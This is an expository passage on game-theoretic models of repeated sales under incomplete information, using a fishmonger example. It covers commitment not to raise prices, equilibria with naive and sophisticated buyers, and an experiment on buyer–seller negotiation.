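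Pei explains how Schmidt limits the time a fishmonger can spend trying to wear the buyer down with high prices. The fishmonger, as the uninformed player, makes risky offers only if he expects one to succeed soon. Each time a series of such offers fails, he becomes more convinced that he faces the toughest type, so he will endure at most K refusals. Let L be the number of later rounds that together outweigh the current one, so that L = 2 when γ = 0.75. Working backwards from the last of the K refusals, Schmidt shows that risky offers can occur only in the final K × L rounds.

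The proof gives only a loose limit on how early risky offers can begin. If the buyer values the good at 2, the highest cost is 1 and has probability 1/2, and both discount factors are 0.75, the limit allows them to begin well over a hundred rounds before the end. The theorem therefore describes very long games better than games of fifty rounds. With more than two types, the theorem also assumes that the informed player's answers depend only on his own type, the current offer and the other side's current beliefs.

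With only two rounds, prices can do better than the lowest value. Let values be uniform on [0,1], let both players count the days equally, and let t be the lowest value that buys on day one. After a refusal, the fishmonger charges the best price for values below t, which is t/2. After an acceptance he charges t, provided t is at least 1/2. A buyer with value t gains nothing on day two if he has already bought, so he is indifferent only if the first price is also t/2. Writing p for that price, the fishmonger's expected revenue is

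p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − 2p) = 3p − 5p².

Revenue is highest at p = 0.3, where it equals the 0.45 mentioned in the first section. The seller asks 0.3, buyers with values below 0.6 refuse, and he asks them for 0.3 again.

Devanur and colleagues prove that with three or more rounds, no equilibrium exists in which the seller never randomises and the buyer always follows a simple cut-off. In a three-round game, a buyer whose value is at the first-round cut-off would have to be indifferent between accepting and refusing the first price. If he accepts, he gets no surplus in later rounds. If he refuses, he can buy in round two at no more than the first price and again in round three for less than his value, so he is better off refusing.

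### A promise not to raise the price

The fishmonger does much better if he can promise never to charge more than a price the buyer has already accepted. He remains free to cut the price after a refusal. Telephone companies do something similar with annual contracts.

Buyers can now accept without fear of paying more tomorrow. After an acceptance the price stays where it is, because the seller may not raise it and has no reason to lower it. For uniform values and equally weighted days, Devanur and colleagues derive an equilibrium with these results:

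| Days | First price | Lowest value that buys at once | Expected revenue | Revenue from a committed price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 25 |

Revenue grows roughly as the square root of half the number of days, but without any promise it stays below a fixed limit. Even so, most buyers in the hundred-day game refuse a first price of 0.12 because they expect the price to fall.

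In an endless game with geometric discounting, this promise turns repeated sales into the sale of a single durable good. A buyer who accepts a price once buys at that price for ever, so both players' payoffs are those of a single sale multiplied by the total weight Γ = 1/(1 − γ). Devanur and colleagues show that every cut-off equilibrium of the single-sale game has a counterpart in the repeated game. This result requires geometric weights. With a fixed last day, a buyer who accepts on day one gets more fish than one who accepts on day five, so the multiplier changes from round to round.

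One well-known equilibrium of the single-sale game has the seller always charge the same fraction of the highest value still possible. For uniform values, that fraction is

(√(1 − γ) − (1 − γ))/γ.

With γ = 0.75, the fishmonger starts at a price of 1/3, and buyers with values above 2/3 accept. He earns 0.67 over the whole game, compared with 1 if he could commit to a price of 1/2. With γ = 0.99, he starts at 0.09 and earns 4.5, compared with 25 from the committed price.

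The seller might do better in another equilibrium. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere proved in 1989 that when both players are patient enough, equilibria of the single-sale game can give the seller almost any revenue between zero and what he could earn with full commitment. In the high-revenue equilibria, he lowers his price very slowly. If he ever cuts it faster, buyers expect him to charge almost nothing soon, so they wait. His reputation for cutting slowly therefore partly substitutes for a binding promise.

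Devanur and colleagues also interpret the discount factor as a probability. In their formal definition, which is correct, the discount factor is 1 − δ and the game ends after each round with probability δ. But in two passages about the single-sale game, they give the ending probability as 1 − δ, which is the probability that the game continues. With a discount factor of 0.9, this would make the chance of ending 90% instead of 10%. The error doesn't affect their theorems.

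### Buyers who don't think ahead

Real buyers differ in how far they look ahead. Patel and colleagues consider a seller who faces both "sophisticated" buyers, who plan for later prices, and "naive" buyers, who accept any price below their value. The seller can't tell them apart and can't commit to future prices.

In the two-day game with uniform values, the seller's revenue is 0.571 when all buyers are naive and 0.45 when all are sophisticated, but it is lowest, at about 0.436, when 63% are sophisticated. The seller can therefore be worse off with some naive buyers than with none, because a naive buyer refuses only when his value is low, which makes a sophisticated buyer's refusal more convincing. When more than about 37% of buyers are sophisticated, the seller would earn more if he could commit to charging 1/2 on both days.

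In an endless game, naive buyers instead rule out an equilibrium in which the fishmonger gives his fish away every day. This equilibrium exists if all buyers are sophisticated and γ is at least 1/2. Buyers refuse any positive price, because anyone who accepted one would face very high prices afterwards. If even one buyer in a thousand is naive, the equilibrium fails, because the seller could earn something by charging a positive price every day.

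Patel and colleagues construct an alternative for values of 1, 10 and 20, each equally likely, with γ = 2/3 and very few naive buyers. The seller first asks 2. Only sophisticated buyers with a value of 20 accept, among the sophisticated buyers, and they pay 10 in every later round. Everyone else pays 1 from round 2 on. A buyer with a value of 20 gets 18 + 2 × 10 = 38 by accepting and 2 × 19 = 38 by refusing, so he is willing to accept. The seller earns about 8.7. He would earn 3 by always charging 1, and 20 if he could commit to a price of 10 or 20.

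They also prove a minimum revenue for every cut-off equilibrium that shares two features of this example, however few buyers are naive. For uniform values this minimum is γ/4, whereas commitment would earn about Γ/4 when nearly everyone is sophisticated. The guaranteed share of commitment revenue is therefore γ(1 − γ), which is a quarter at γ = 1/2 but only 1% at γ = 0.99. So the seller does not give the fish away in these equilibria, but the guaranteed share is small when buyers are very patient.

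### An experiment with sellers and buyers

Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995), in *An Experimental Study of Buyer-Seller Negotiation with One-Sided Incomplete Information*, tested the single-sale game on 48 students in North Carolina. The buyer drew a card that set the good's value at a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100. The seller, who didn't see the card, named a price, then a new one after each refusal. Every refusal multiplied both players' eventual profits by a discount factor of 1/3, 2/3 or 0.9, which both knew.

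Each student played 18 games per session, half as seller and half as buyer, with changing partners. Sixteen students came back for two more sessions. The experimenters paid each student the average profit from three randomly chosen games, plus $5. They ended a game if the buyer could no longer gain even a dollar, which happened in fewer than 6% of games.

The predictions in the table come from the equilibrium in which the seller always charges the same fraction of the highest remaining value.

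| Discount factor | Predicted first price | First session | Third session | Predicted seller's profit | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $44.9 | $45.8 | $38.2 | $22.5 | $25.0 | $25.8 |
| 2/3 | $36.6 | $52.1 | $47.1 | $18.4 | $25.4 | $24.4 |
| 0.9 | $24.0 | $60.9 | $55.3 | $12.2 | $25.5 | $27.1 |

In theory, patient buyers force the seller to start with a low price. In the experiment, sellers started higher when delay cost less, perhaps because a refusal seemed less risky to them. Experience strengthened this pattern. In the first session, 23 of the 48 sellers had average first prices in exactly the reverse of the predicted order, and only two had them in the predicted order. By the third session, all 16 sellers had them in the reverse order.

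Sellers could charge high prices because buyers accepted offers too soon. At a discount factor of 0.9 in the first session, buyers made 72% of their purchases at the first or second price that was no higher than their value. The share was 93% at a discount factor of 2/3 and 99% at 1/3. In the third session, given how quickly sellers were cutting prices at 0.9, buyers in 44 games should have waited for the sixth offer, but on average they bought around the third.

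Rapoport and colleagues conclude that these rules of thumb are also inconsistent with all the other equilibria. They doubt that attitudes to risk explain the results, because the same students played both roles and would have had to dislike risk as buyers and seek it as sellers. They suggest that people may think it fair for the seller to get the larger share, since he owns the good to begin with.

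The early purchases had one benefit for both sides. In the third session, pairs realised between 69% and 81% of the possible surplus, more than the equilibrium predicted at every discount factor. Sellers averaged about $25 whatever the discount factor, which is what a seller who could commit to a single price of $50 would expect to earn.
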